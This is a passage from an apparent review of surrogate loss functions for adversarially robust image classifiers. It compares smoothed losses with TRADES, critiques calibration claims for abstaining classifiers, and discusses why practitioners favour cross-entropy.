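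Both 2023 papers compare their smoothed losses with TRADES, the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES minimizes the cross-entropy on the clean input plus a penalty for changes in the prediction within the ball. Both papers use wide residual networks, with 70 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 34 layers for SVHN, and train them with no extra data and ε = 8/255. Each table entry gives the clean accuracy, then the accuracy under AutoAttack.

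| Dataset | TRADES | Smoothed loss of Awasthi, Mao and colleagues | Smoothed loss of Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.34%, 57.05% | 86.63%, 57.46% | 86.16%, 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.56%, 29.93% | 62.25%, 30.63% | 63.10%, 31.05% |
| SVHN | 93.03%, 57.84% | 94.31%, 58.08% | 93.98%, 58.13% |

Robust accuracy rises by 0.2 to 1.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.5. The standard deviations over three runs are mostly 0.1 to 0.3, so most of these gains are real, though the smallest, 0.24 on SVHN, could be noise.

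These results are poor evidence for the theory, however. Neither paper compares its method with a network trained on the ρ-margin loss itself, so we cannot tell whether the link to that loss helped. For n classes, the proof of Mao and colleagues also requires ν to be at least √(n−1)/ρ. With ρ = 1, that is 3 for CIFAR-10 and about 10 for CIFAR-100, but their experiments set ν to 1 by default. On CIFAR-10 they also replaced cross-entropy in the first term with a loss between cross-entropy and the sum-exponential loss. This loss is further from the bounded losses than cross-entropy is, and it gave similar results. Zhong's dissertation, which brings this work together, also uses the smoothed losses for its experiments on attacked networks.

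### Classifiers that may abstain

*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) extends shifted losses to linear classifiers that can abstain, which is useful in medical diagnosis, for example. These classifiers predict a label only if the absolute value of the score exceeds a threshold q. The loss is 1 for a mistake and d for abstaining, where d is less than 1/2. Under attack, the loss is 0 if the input's margin exceeds q + ε, d if the margin lies between −q + ε and q + ε, and 1 if it is lower.

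This cost has two steps, so the surrogate does too. The shifted double sigmoid loss is

2d·σ(α − τ − q) + 2(1−d)·σ(α − τ + q), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(μu)),

where μ sets the steepness. The shifted double ramp loss has straight slopes instead of curves. Shah and colleagues conjecture that both are calibrated and support this with plots of the conditional risk.

The conditions they check seem to be wrong. Their theorem requires the best score at η = 1/2 to lie near 0, where the classifier abstains, and the best score for every η above 1/2 to lie beyond q + ε, where it predicts +1. But with d = 0.2 and η = 0.6, abstaining has an expected loss of 0.2 and predicting +1 has an expected loss of 0.4, so a calibrated loss should lead the classifier to abstain. The switch from abstaining to predicting +1 should happen at η = 1 − d, as in the optimal rule that the paper quotes.

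No continuous loss can meet both conditions. If scores near 0 are strictly better than large scores at η = 1/2, they remain better when η is slightly higher, because a small change in η changes the expected loss only slightly. In the plots, with μ = 3, the best score of the double sigmoid was large at η = 0.54 but still near 0 at η = 0.51, and the researchers had to lower μ to 2.65 to move it away from 0. Their claim that a single μ works for every η above 1/2 cannot be right. Their negative result for convex losses rests on the same conditions, so it needs a new proof.

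The experiments are also hard to interpret. The data are points in the plane that a straight line separates, except that 5% of the labels in a band around the line are flipped. Training has three stages: fit a classifier with the unshifted loss, attack it once to create perturbed examples, and fit a second classifier to these with the shifted loss. With the double sigmoid, no classifier had an average cost below d, the cost of abstaining on every input, and a few did abstain on every input. Even without an attack, no classifier was right on more than 51% of the points it labeled. A plain linear classifier could label about 98% of these points correctly, so the training must have failed.

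### What practitioners use, and why

Practitioners rely on cross-entropy. In 2023, Awasthi and colleagues described the frequently used surrogates as cross-entropy at the attacked input and TRADES, which also uses cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the hinge and cross-entropy losses as common choices. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no network trained under attack with a ramp, ρ-margin or shifted sigmoid loss. The searches did not systematically cover the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, or the training papers of 2025 and 2026, so there may well be exceptions.

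Habit probably explains part of this. The 2025 text defines surrogates as differentiable functions that lie above the classification error. Taken literally, this excludes the ρ-margin loss, which has corners, and the shifted sigmoid, which is below 1 at margin 0 unless rescaled. But the hinge loss also has a corner, so the definition can hardly be why people don't use the ρ-margin loss. Frank gives a more practical criterion, that people choose a loss for its well-behaved derivative, which strongly favors cross-entropy.

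The mismatch between binary theory and multiclass tasks is a weaker explanation. Awasthi and colleagues (2023) prove a bound for a multiclass version of the ρ-margin loss that covers neural networks, although the bound contains extra terms that vanish only under further conditions. Having many classes does make saturation worse, though, as the CIFAR-100 result shows.

Saturation is a good reason not to train a network from scratch with the ρ-margin loss, but a weaker reason to avoid all consistent losses, because a loss can pass the zero-margin test and still have a useful gradient.

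The best explanation may be that image classes seem to be far enough apart for convex losses to be consistent too, so image classifiers don't need a special consistent loss. The gap between clean and robust accuracy then probably has another cause. Awasthi and colleagues report that it is not hard to reach 100% robust accuracy when training on the training and test images together. The networks are therefore flexible enough to classify the test images robustly, but they fail to learn this from the training images alone. Mao and colleagues likewise see generalisation as a key issue. Consistency does not address generalisation, so switching to a consistent loss would probably leave most of the 42% robust error on CIFAR-10.
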